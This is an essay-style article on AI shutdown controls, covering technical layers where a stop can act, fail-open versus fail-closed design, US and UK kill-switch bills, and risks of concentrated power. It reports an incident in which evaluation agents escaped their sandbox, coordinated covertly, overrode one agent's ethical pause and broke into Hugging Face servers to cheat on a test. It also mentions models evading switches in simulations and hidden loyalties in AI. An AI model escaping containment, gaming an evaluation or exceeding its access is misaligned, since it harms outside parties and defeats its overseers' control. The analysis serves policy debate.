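# Central shutdown controls for AI and the dangers of concentrated power

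## What it takes to stop an AI system, and who can do it

An AI shutdown control, popularly called a "kill switch", is any means by which a person or institution can stop a running AI system. Refineries and chemical plants have long had automatic systems that halt a process when conditions become dangerous. In 2026, legislators in the United States and Britain proposed such controls for AI, and some of the proposals would let officials order their use. A central control can end a disaster early, but it also gives its holder power over everyone who depends on the system.

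Suppose a company serves one AI model to several million customers. A hospital uses it to check prescriptions, a haulage firm uses it to plan routes, and a man is using it to fill in a tax form. The company's engineers then find that copies of the model working for another customer are breaking into outside computer networks. An engineer types one command, and within a minute the model stops working for everyone. This ends the break-ins, but it also interrupts the prescription checks and all the other work. In *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, McEachran (2026) tells organisations to plan for such a shutdown because it could disrupt daily work around the world.

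A missed stop is a shutdown that was needed but came too late or never happened. A wrongful stop is one that should not have happened, whether through error, sabotage or abuse. If the engineer had waited until morning to be sure, the company would have had a missed stop. If the alarm was false, or an intruder typed the command, the hospital suffered a wrongful stop. Guarding against either error tends to make the other more likely. Letting anyone on the night shift press the button makes a shutdown fast but easy to trigger wrongly, while requiring several keyholders to agree makes mistakes rarer but takes longer.

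In engineering, a single point of failure is a component whose failure brings down everything that depends on it. If a hospital can check prescriptions only with an AI model, the model and the system that can switch it off are both single points of failure.

### What there is to stop

A modern AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are produced by training. The weights do nothing until a computer loads them and runs a user's text through them to produce an answer. This step is called inference, and for the largest models it requires specialised chips, usually in a data centre. Most customers never handle the weights. Their software sends requests over the internet to the developer's API (application programming interface), which lets one program use another, and receives answers back.

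An agent is a model set up to act as well as answer. Software passes the model's output to tools that can run code, send email or make payments. It then feeds the results back to the model for the next step. This loop can run for hours without human involvement.

How hard a model is to stop depends largely on who has the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps them and sells access, so a closed model that one company serves from data centres it controls is among the easiest to stop. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot switch off the copies, so one that thousands of people have already downloaded is among the hardest.

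### Where a stop can act

*AI Kill Switches*, an explainer by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorts shutdown methods by the level of technology at which they act. Each level has at least one "intervention owner", the party with technical control, who need not be the system's developer. The action at each level can be narrow or broad. For example, an operator may disconnect one chip or a whole building. The rough comparison of levels below assumes that the intervention owner is willing to act and knows what to stop.

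| Layer | Who holds the control | Speed | What else stops | Can the holder undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | Chip makers, exporting governments | Months to years | Other projects of the buyers cut off | Yes, but the lost time is gone |
| On-chip licence (proposed) | Whoever issues the licence | Up to the length of the licence | Everything on the affected chips | Yes, with a new licence |
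| Data-centre power and networks | Operator, utility, network carriers | Minutes, or far longer with backup power | Every tenant of the building | Yes, though work in progress may be lost |
| Cloud account | Cloud provider | Minutes | All that the customer runs there | Yes, if the provider kept the data |
| Developer's serving system | Developer | Seconds to minutes | Every user of the model | Yes, quickly |
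| User accounts and credentials | Developer, employer, login provider | Seconds to minutes | The work of one user, agent or firm | Yes |
| Services the agent acts on | Banks, email hosts, code repositories | Seconds, one action at a time | Very little | The block, yes; actions already taken, often not |

Cutting off the supply of chips limits what a developer can build or serve next year, but it doesn't stop a model that is already running. Controls inside the chip could go further. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists remote enforcement through hardware among the options open to policymakers. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes a scheme in which a co-processor would hold a cryptographic certificate that a regulator could renew or revoke. A chip could disable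 itself if its owner tried to bypass the controls.

This is the only layer that could reach the downloaded copies without anyone first finding them one by one, because the chip needs its licence whatever weights it runs. But copies on older chips without the mechanism would keep running. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), the Center for a New American Security, a think tank that proposed such an operating licence in 2024, holds that existing versions need hardening against attack and that the countries with access to these chips would have to coordinate. If the licence doesn't depend on what the chip is doing, withholding it stops the hospital's work along with the attacker's.

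Cutting a data centre's power or network connections from outside may fail to stop or isolate an AI system. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) places several controls at the data centre itself, including chip kill switches and limits on the connections between chips. Cutting the electricity from outside is much cruder. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) ranks it last of six responses, as the least precise and the costliest, and reports two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centres running after the grid connection failed. An operator inside the building can cut the power more effectively, but may be unwilling, out of reach or compromised, and a court order takes time. Cutting the network from outside requires reaching many private carriers, and one missed path leaves the system connected.

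The closed model runs in a finite list of buildings, but its software may move elsewhere when one is shut down. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds*, written for the financial technology trade, points out that firms build their applications to survive the loss of a site, so that traffic moves to another region and backup environments start up. This redundancy keeps software running through a shutdown order just as it does through a fire. Unrelated tenants of the same data centers may have no such protection, so shutting down the target could also take down trading or settlement systems. No one has a complete list of the places where the open-weight model runs. Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that running one copy of a large model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, a small fraction of what training needs, so there are many possible sites, and they can be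 small.

A cloud provider can close a customer's account without shutting down the rest of the data center. Sastry and colleagues describe how investigators might trace harmful output to a model, and how the provider might then shut the system down and help identify who deployed it, much as web hosts take down sites that sell illegal drugs. The provider can stop the closed model this way if the developer rents the provider's machines. It can stop a downloaded copy only on its own hardware, and only if it knows which customer is running it. To find out, it has to monitor what customers do, which reduces their privacy.

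A closed model can be stopped most quickly, and restarted most easily, through the developer's own serving system. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told Hall that a shutdown is "probably technically trivial" if one company controls the servers, but he thought it almost impossible on a global scale. He saw motive as the obstacle at the smaller scale, since a company that halts its product loses business and disrupts its operations. Promises have done little to change that. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies pledged not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not keep below set thresholds, but the pledge had no legal force and did not define the thresholds (Sloan, 2024, *Tech companies have agreed to an AI ‘kill switch’*).

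This layer doesn't exist for the open-weight model. Its developer can take down the download page, but that doesn't remove the thousands of copies already downloaded. A developer can also lose control of a closed model. Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical mid-sized firm that licenses closed weights for private use, adapts them for commercial cyber operations and runs the resulting agent on leased machines. The licence governs what the firm may build and sell, but it doesn't give the developer a way to turn the agent off.

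Credentials are the passwords, tokens and keys that let an agent into other systems. Blocking them can disable an agent without changing its weights, so this layer works on both models if somebody manages the agent's access. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells a product that works this way. According to Axios, it lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company's account. No other layer offers much finer control. Its weakness is that operators cannot revoke credentials they don't know about, and Colgan and colleagues report that agents have already acquired and used such credentials.

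The last layer of control is the services that receive an AI system's requests. A bank can refuse a payment, and a code repository can reject an upload, whichever model sent it and wherever the weights are. Safeguards that users, deployers and these services hold for themselves are called edge control. But each service protects only itself, and has to tell harmful requests from ordinary ones. Services also matter after a model is stopped, as A-Team Insight points out. Stopping the model doesn't cancel the jobs an agent has queued, undo its changes to records or halt other programs it has instructed, so somebody still has to freeze the queues and withdraw the tool permissions.

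One company can stop the closed model quickly and reversibly, but doing so cuts off service to every customer. Nobody can stop the open-weight model this way. The remaining options are a chip licence, which does not yet exist at scale, or sustained work by many providers and services, each of which can deal with the copies and requests it sees.

### When the control point is lost

A computer system's control plane is the part that issues commands to the rest, such as start, stop or revoke access. It can break, or an attacker can cut it off, and what happens then depends on how the system was designed.

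Some systems run until they receive an order to stop. If the control plane fails, they keep running and customers may notice nothing, but a stop order can no longer reach them, so an emergency during the failure would lead to a missed stop. Engineers call this failing open. Other systems fail closed, which means they run only while they keep receiving permission and stop if it ceases for any reason. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall a signal that every data-centre chip must receive each minute to keep working. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the company built its halt system for research models to fail closed, so output ceases if the halt system itself goes down. That seems a sound choice for research runs, because a false stop mostly wastes time. For the hospital, a fault at the permission server would cause a wrongful stop that nobody ordered.

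Longer licences reduce this problem, but they also let a dangerous system run for longer after a decision to stop it. If each licence lasts for a time L and each chip renews at a shorter interval r, a dangerous system may continue for up to L after the decision, because its licence may have just been issued. If the issuing server breaks down instead, a chip that was about to renew has only L − r left, so that is the longest breakdown every chip is sure to survive. Since L − r is always less than L, a scheme that relies on expiry alone can never guarantee that chips will keep running through a breakdown longer than the delay it allows a dangerous system. With week-long licences and daily renewal, the hospital is safe through a six-day breakdown, but a rogue agent may have seven days. An added stop signal can shorten the delay, but only while the control plane works.

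### Why AI computing has chokepoints

A chokepoint is a place that many users or systems must pass through, so whoever controls it can cut them off. The case for looking for one in computing hardware goes back to Sastry and colleagues, who argued that computing power is the easiest input to AI to govern. It is detectable, because a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. It is excludable, because a chip that one person is using is unavailable to others, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and measure their speed. Very few firms supply it. According to the paper, Taiwan's TSMC had about 90 per cent of the contract market for advanced chips in 2020, and Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the main AI chips. One Dutch company,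 ASML, made all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that TSMC relied on.

Ownership of the finished chips has since become more concentrated. The research group Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google alone had about a quarter. Cloud partners own virtually all the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so those partners can also shut down the two developers' systems. One of Anthropic's partners is a competitor, xAI, which agreed in 2026 to rent it an entire data centre.

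These figures are enough to make a central stop practical for the closed model, but they fall well short of covering all the world's AI chips. Epoch AI puts the world total at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, a unit that converts other chips into H100s by speed. The 29 per cent outside the five big owners is then nearly 6 million, more than three times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. At a few dozen chips a copy, one per cent of that remainder could run roughly a thousand copies of a large model. Sastry and colleagues counted the concentration of power among the risks of governing AI through its hardware, and advised regulators to leave small-scale computing alone, which would put many downloaded copies beyond a central switch by design.

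## The case for a central power to shut AI down

People who want a central stop do not all want to stop the same thing. Some want a button for emergencies, and others want to keep developers from training the most dangerous systems at all. Their reasoning comes down to four shared premises:

1. Harm from an AI system can spread faster than many separate parties can agree on a response.
2. A developer pays for stopping its own product while most of the harm falls on others, so it hesitates.
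3. Some harms are permanent, but a shutdown is reversible.
4. Nobody now has clear authority to order a stop.

If all four hold, some public body should have a shutdown power, meaning both the legal authority and the technical means to make an AI system stop.

### Who wants the power

ControlAI, a campaign group that works on the risk of human extinction from AI, wants an emergency off switch for AI. Its essay *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, from about 2023, describes the switch as a set of procedures more than a physical device. An engineer who sees another company's system misbehaving might need hours or days to reach the right people there and persuade them to act. ControlAI therefore wants governments to be able to stop several companies at once, and heads of government to be able to warn one another, as Washington and Moscow can over their hotline. It also proposes that all advanced AI services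 shut down for five minutes every six months as a drill.

In Britain the group worked with Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, on an amendment that would let a minister order data centres to shut down as a last resort. In a June 2026 speech to MPs, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies* (2026), Sobel said most of the public would be surprised to learn that "there is no big red button" for a dangerous data centre. He was concerned about AI-driven cyber-attacks and the use of British data centres to develop superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, he thinks superintelligence outside human control could do as much harm as a nuclear strike. Just over ten MPs backed the amendment, though Sobel counts over 125 parliamentarians behind ControlAI's broader call for binding rules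 on the most powerful AI.

In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. The bill would require the largest developers to keep a working way to slow or stop their models, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) cites a poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who backs the bill, argued that companies that can stop their agents will release them sooner and win customers with more at stake. When an interviewer asked President Trump in April whether AI needs safeguards or a kill switch, he said "there should be", according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI’s President and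 CEO on Trump’s support for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026).

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, defines an "off switch" as the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure for restricting dangerous AI development and deployment worldwide. The 2025 research agenda of the same name compares a future with an off switch to three others. In the first, governments regulate lightly, much as they do today. In the second, the United States builds advanced AI first and takes control of everyone else's. In the third, countries hold one another back by sabotage. MIRI's researchers found an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all three. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), they expect that a world with an off switch would probably use it to halt frontier development for a long time. Such a halt need not stop a hospital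 from checking prescriptions with AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) drafts terms that would stop dangerous advances and leave today's safe applications running.

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, so he is asking for a power over his own company. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) compares frontier models to aircraft. Under its proposal, qualified outsiders would test the largest models, and the government could block or reverse the release of any that failed. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) sets out five principles for legislation. The technology commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points out that two of these principles together come close to a licence to train, because an agency could stop a company from training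 a model at all, even when no disaster is imminent.

Blocking a training run has advantages over switching off a running system that help Amodei's case. Officials have time to hear evidence because the model has not been released. A mistake also does less harm to bystanders, since hospitals, for example, do not yet depend on the model. The main drawback is delay, though the power would also give officials a say in which companies get ahead.

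Amodei is less enthusiastic about emergency switches. *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发* (Long Yue (龙玥), 2026) describes a CBS interview in which he said he had not studied the Lieu bill closely. He said a switch was not the only solution and that a capable enough model might evade it, as models had done in simulations. He compared safety measures to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places, so that a stack of them lets little through.

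### The breach of Hugging Face

The event that supporters cite most began in July 2026 as an OpenAI test of how well several of its models could break into software. One was a research model that the company never planned to release. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have and relied on isolated virtual computers to contain them. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

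Agents that got stuck looked for the answers elsewhere. They found ways to get onto the internet and leave one another messages, though OpenAI had set them to work separately, and they began to divide up the work. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents eventually broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on the evaluation. Over several days they ran their own code on dozens of the company's servers and took a limited amount of private data. One agent reasoned that it should not harm a real company's systems, and paused. Another then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Many agents already had the answers they needed, but carried on because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found them.

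OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not grasp the significance of this activity. They had the damaged service rebuilt and resumed the tests. The agents got hold of Hugging Face accounts on 10 July. Hugging Face publicly reported an intrusion on 16 July, when nobody yet knew that the agents were OpenAI's. On 19 July an alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity, and the company began stopping the test runs that day. It linked the activity to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July and announced the link on 21 July. OpenAI later quarantined the research model's weights and delayed its frontier training runs.

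Lieu and Moran introduced their bill on 23 July. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the breach spurred lawmakers who were already nervous about the hacking skills of new models. The breach probably influenced the bill's urgency more than its contents, since two days is very little time to draft a bipartisan bill, and Moran had introduced a bill on incident reporting the month before. The bill also only partly fits the breach, because Lieu's office describes a remedy for future cases in which "a deployed AI model goes rogue", while the models in July were under internal evaluation. Amodei's proposal covers models at that stage.

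### Can harm outrun negotiation?

A stock market accident shows how much money faulty software can lose in minutes. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares, started using new software. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, which still held a disused routine that incoming orders set off. While handling 212 small customer orders, the system sent millions of orders into the market in about 45 minutes and traded over 397 million shares. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute, and investors had to rescue it within days.

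Knight could have disconnected the system at any time. But it had no adequate procedure for deciding when to do so, and its staff tried to repair the fault while trading continued. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which triggered the old routine on those as well.

The case shows that a firm needs a working stop and someone with standing orders to use it. It is weaker evidence that an outside authority should control the stop. According to Politico, $100 million of economic damage is one of the events that could trigger an order under the Lieu–Moran bill. At Knight's average rate, losses would pass that amount in ten minutes, and a cabinet secretary who must first consult two other officials could hardly act that fast.

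In the Hugging Face breach, the main delay was in detection. Nine days passed between the agents' first access to Hugging Face accounts and the alert at OpenAI, which began stopping the runs that same day. The period from 16 to 20 July is closer to what ControlAI fears, because the victim knew of the attack but the developer did not know that it was responsible. An official with a shutdown switch would not have known either. They could have stopped every likely developer or asked each one to search its logs, and the second option depends more on a duty to report and answer questions than on a switch.

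In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) feared in September that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which would be worse than either case. If he is right, a response that requires many companies to agree could easily come too late. The record so far shows that automated systems can do great harm within minutes, but negotiation did not cause the delay in either the Knight or the Hugging Face case.

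### Would a developer hesitate?

The developer is likely to hesitate because it weighs only its own share of the damage. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 billion of damage tomorrow, so the expected damage is $100 million. Shutting it down for the day would cost the developer $20 million and its customers $30 million, so stopping is worth the total cost of $50 million. But if the developer expects to bear only a tenth of the damage, through lawsuits and lost reputation, it compares an expected loss of $10 million with a certain loss of $20 million, and keeps the model running.

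Stronger liability would make the developer bear more of the damage, but a company can't pay out more than it is worth, and the harms that most worry supporters could be many times larger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that safety needs regulation as well as liability, and agrees because the incentives "do not line up".

Anthropic's conduct is some evidence of this pressure. In November 2026 the company said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that Amodei himself recommended 60 to 90 days, and links the difference to investors' demands and the race between companies.

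But developers do sometimes stop voluntarily. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Parekh reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September. These examples all concern the pace of development, and none shows a developer refusing to switch off a system that it knew was doing serious harm. In July, OpenAI moved quickly once it knew.

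Even so, the premise that the developer may hesitate is the most important of the four. If harm is fast and permanent, someone must be able to stop the system, but the law could require the developer to keep a working shutdown control and use it. The case for letting an outsider give the order rests mainly on the possibility that the developer won't or can't. The evidence so far supports such a power better as a backstop against a reluctant company than as the normal way to handle an emergency. The costs also raise a problem for supporters, because an official who orders a shutdown pays neither the developer's $20 million nor the customers' $30 million but would take much of the blame for a disaster, and so may order a shutdown too quickly.

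### What can be undone

It is reasonable to tolerate some false alarms because a developer can restart a model soon after stopping it, whereas stolen data and lost lives cannot be recovered. The same reasoning supports ControlAI's drills, since ten minutes a year without AI services is a small disruption in return for knowing that the shutdown works.

The premise is weaker for systems that people depend on. Even a short shutdown can do permanent harm if a hospital has no other way to catch a dangerous prescription, so supporters of a fast shutdown switch also need to call for backups.

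The argument that a halt is reversible weakens further as the halt gets longer. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI can bring such cures forward, a halt of several years would mean the deaths of people who would otherwise have been cured, and lifting the halt would not bring them back. MIRI can reply that human extinction would kill far more people and leave nobody to resume the research. So the argument for a long halt depends on how likely extinction is without one, and reversibility adds little to it.

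### Who has the authority now

Supporters have good grounds for calling the law unclear. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call, in *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), that no law guarantees that companies can shut down a system that slips out of control. Sobel makes a similar complaint about Britain, which has data centres but no power to close them in an AI emergency.

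But the government can act even when its authority is unclear. In June the US Commerce Department took two Anthropic models offline using export controls, a law that Lieu's office thinks it had to use "awkwardly". Supporters can therefore make only a narrower claim, that the government can sometimes stop a model but only with a law made for another purpose. That is a reason for Congress to write the power into law, but it doesn't settle who should hold it. A statute could give it to a minister, a court, an independent agency or several of them jointly.

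### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more general argument for strong central prevention in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial technologies) or grey (mixed ones). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody knows how to undo an invention. Nuclear weapons might have been a black ball if anyone could have built them in a kitchen, because cities could not have survived for long. They turned out to need rare materials and large factories, but physicists could not have known this in advance.

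Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or world economic output falling by more than half for over a decade. In the default condition, states can't police their people closely enough to reliably prevent acts that nearly everyone condemns. The world also has no dependable way to solve its most serious global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

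Ordinary deterrence fails when these features combine. Suppose ten million people have the means to cause a catastrophe, and in any year one in a million of them would choose to. We would expect ten attempts a year, with less than a one in 20,000 chance of a year without any. Punishing the culprits afterwards doesn't help if the first success ends civilisation. Bostrom considers giving up dangerous lines of research and changing people's motives, but thinks neither could be complete enough. That leaves extremely effective policing to stop individuals, and effective global governance to stop states. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a device that continuously films and records them, and software checks the recordings for signs of danger.

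He acknowledges that such surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion, or let an intolerant majority force its views on everyone else. A world government could end useful competition between states, and would itself be a single point of failure. He also discusses a milder plan, building the system but keeping it in reserve, and warns that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism" even if nobody intends to use it. As a safeguard, he suggests requiring the permission of several independent parties before the system will run. He presents the hypothesis as a considerable reason for strong prevention, but one that other considerations may outweigh.

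Supporters of an AI switch can cite Bostrom's idea that some dangers must be prevented because they can't be remedied afterward. But his argument is strongest when many people have a dangerous capability, and the powers that Lieu and Sobel propose act on a small number of companies or buildings. Those powers are less dangerous than the system Bostrom describes, but they also protect against much less. For example, they would do little about an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Controlling such a model would take something like MIRI's worldwide off switch, along with worldwide monitoring.

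### The reply to the charge of abuse

Critics warn that a government able to shut AI down will eventually use that power to punish opponents or favour friends. Supporters answer first that the power already exists in a worse form. Developers can cut off their customers today, and in June the government found a way to make one do so. Lieu wants the government to have a "clear authority and process". With that, companies would at least know when an order is lawful, and courts would have a standard for judging it. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that rejecting the bill would leave the government powerless. But officials might use the power more often if the bill passed, because a power that Congress has approved is easier to use than an improvised one.

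They also propose limits on these powers. Sobel calls the power he proposes a last resort. Lieu and Moran want a graduated response that starts with slowing a system down, and want companies to preserve records so that others can examine what happened. Amodei would confine the power to block a model to four risks: cyber-attacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Officials would have to take account of an outside assessment, and the law would need protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Parekh notes that in November Amodei also asked for a defined administrative process, so that nobody could block a model arbitrarily and in secret. A government that wanted to silence a critical company would then have to present its order as a response to one of the four risks. How much that would restrain the government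 depends on whether anyone independent can check the claim.

The boldest answer is that powerful AI could also lead to tyranny if nobody can shut it down. Amodei argues in the same essay that AI could let a small group seize power suddenly. Human soldiers may refuse an unlawful order, but a fully automated army of drones could obey it. He therefore wants autonomous weapons, and the systems that direct them, to be subject to court orders, legislation and senior human commanders. A judge's power to order a shutdown would then be a check on the government itself, but only if the judge could halt the machines without the cooperation of the officials who command them.

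## The case against concentrating that power

A shutdown power could help someone seize control of a country or let one country coerce another. It could also protect large AI companies from smaller competitors and leave society relying on a single defence. Critics often combine these objections, but they call for different remedies, and a remedy for one may not address the others.

### Seizing power at home

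A coup has usually needed soldiers to obey, officials to keep the state running, and most of the public to stay at home. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI more capable than people would let a very small group, or even one person, seize power without most of that cooperation. Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, discusses the paper in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

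The paper describes three routes to a coup. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI company could train hidden loyalties into systems that armies and ministries then buy. A few officials or executives could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to design weapons, plan, persuade and break into computers.

None of these routes requires a shutdown power, but having one would make exclusive access much easier to get. Normally a group would have to build better AI than everyone else, which takes years. With a shutdown order, it could gain the same advantage in an afternoon by shutting down everyone else's AI.

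A president who has lost an election could use a central shutdown control against his opponents. Suppose the courts, the newspapers and the opposition all use AI to guard their networks and read documents. The president announces that a rogue agent is loose and orders commercial models to stop, but exempts the systems that the army and his own office run. If his side had 40 per cent of the country's AI capacity and the order stops nine-tenths of the other 60 per cent, everyone else is left with 6 per cent, and he goes from being outmatched to having an advantage of nearly seven to one. Lawyers who could have analysed the order in minutes now need days, while his systems can search opponents' networks and flood the public with messages. He can then renew the order, or let only friendly companies restart.

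Someone with the power to shut down AI services may not even need to use it to get their way. A newspaper that depends on an AI service will hesitate to anger the person who can shut it off. Governments have already cut off the internet during elections and protests, so the temptation to abuse this kind of power is real.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI developers to set and enforce rules against such misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several parties. They want governments to adopt principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. A central switch would weaken this last safeguard. Buying from three suppliers protects a ministry if one of them has hidden a loyalty in its model, but not if an order binds all three. The switch would do less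 to weaken rules that make a model refuse to help with a coup, because those rules also apply to the systems that the president leaves running.

Supporters of a switch reply that it could also stop the president's machines, which is why Amodei wants courts and legislatures to have authority over military AI. They also want to keep the power narrow, and Amodei warns against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power". But if the government's own models are exempt, every order to stop commercial models widens the government's lead, however narrow the grounds.

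A supporter might also accept a greater risk of a human coup in return for a smaller risk of AI takeover. A commenter in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* doubts that this trade is possible, because people who attempt an AI-enabled coup have to trust AI systems to carry it out and can't easily use other people to keep those systems in check. The attempt would therefore make it easy for a misaligned system, one with aims its developers did not intend, to take power. If that is right, a switch that makes coups easier would also undo some of the protection against AI takeover that it was built to provide.

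### Coercion between states

A shutdown switch for AI would also affect users abroad. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, explain how a state can use a shared economic network as a weapon. They argue that these networks tend to grow around a few hubs, whereas many scholars had expected them to spread power out by making everyone depend on everyone else. Newcomers join where most others already are, and leaving is hard unless everyone else leaves too.

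Their main example is SWIFT, the system that banks use to send each other payment instructions. In the 1970s the New York bank now called Citibank was developing a messaging system that it hoped to sell to other banks. Its competitors in Europe and America were afraid of depending on it, so they built SWIFT as a cooperative and put its headquarters near Brussels. By 2016 some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries were sending over 6.5 billion messages a year through SWIFT, which made it a much larger chokepoint than the one the banks had built it to avoid.

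A state with authority over such a hub can gather information about rivals from the traffic that passes through it. This is called the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few guards could watch everyone. The state can also cut rivals off or penalise them for using the hub, which is called the chokepoint effect. SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under European Union sanctions. It suspended several again in 2018 after the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran, although European governments opposed the American sanctions.

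Three conditions have to hold before a hub becomes a weapon:

- Other countries cannot easily route around it.
- The state has physical or legal jurisdiction over it, alone or with allies who agree.
- The state's own laws and agencies allow it to use the hub in this way.

The last condition explains why the United States could not treat the internet as it treated SWIFT. Farrell and Newman found that the United States could require American internet companies to hand over information, but lacked the domestic institutions to make them cut off another country.

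The supply of new AI chips meets the conditions because Nvidia, TSMC and ASML are hard to replace and the United States has export controls. But TSMC is based in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands, so the United States needs cooperation from allies or laws that apply to foreign firms. Export controls also can't stop chips that have already been sold from working, whereas SWIFT can cut off a bank that already uses it by refusing its messages.

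Cloud computing is more like SWIFT. The five companies that own most of the world's AI computing power are all American, and a provider can monitor customers and close their accounts within minutes. A foreign hospital that runs its AI on an American cloud is exposed to both. The legal condition is less certain, but the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models showed that the US government can find a way to stop at least some closed models.

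Models themselves are weaker hubs, because a hospital can change its AI model on its own, while a bank can't leave SWIFT for a system that other banks don't use. But changing developers doesn't escape American jurisdiction if the alternatives are also American. Open-weight models do offer an escape. Farrell and Newman note that their argument is unlikely to apply to commodities that have many suppliers and don't need a shared network, and a model that a hospital has downloaded onto its own chips is close to being such a commodity.

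The threat of a shutdown may matter more than a shutdown. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines such interdependence by the bargaining advantage an actor gains from its position in a network. A government that could stop another country's hospitals from using AI might win a trade dispute without mentioning that power.

Supporters of an international off switch can answer that no one has to control it alone. Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with verification because the two do not trust each other. That would make it harder for either country to use the controls against the other. It would protect Brazil or India less, because they could keep using AI only while two powerful countries agreed that their applications were safe.

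### The dispute over kill switches in chips

A licence inside the chip could stop hardware that a buyer already owns from working, which would remove the main limit on using chips as a weapon. This possibility caused a dispute in 2025, before anyone had built such a system at scale.

In May of that year Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act, and a bipartisan group introduced a companion bill in the House. The bill would create a panopticon effect by requiring export-controlled AI chips to have a way of verifying their location, so that officials could detect smuggling. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and former physicist, also wanted to keep unlicensed chips from starting up, which would add a chokepoint.

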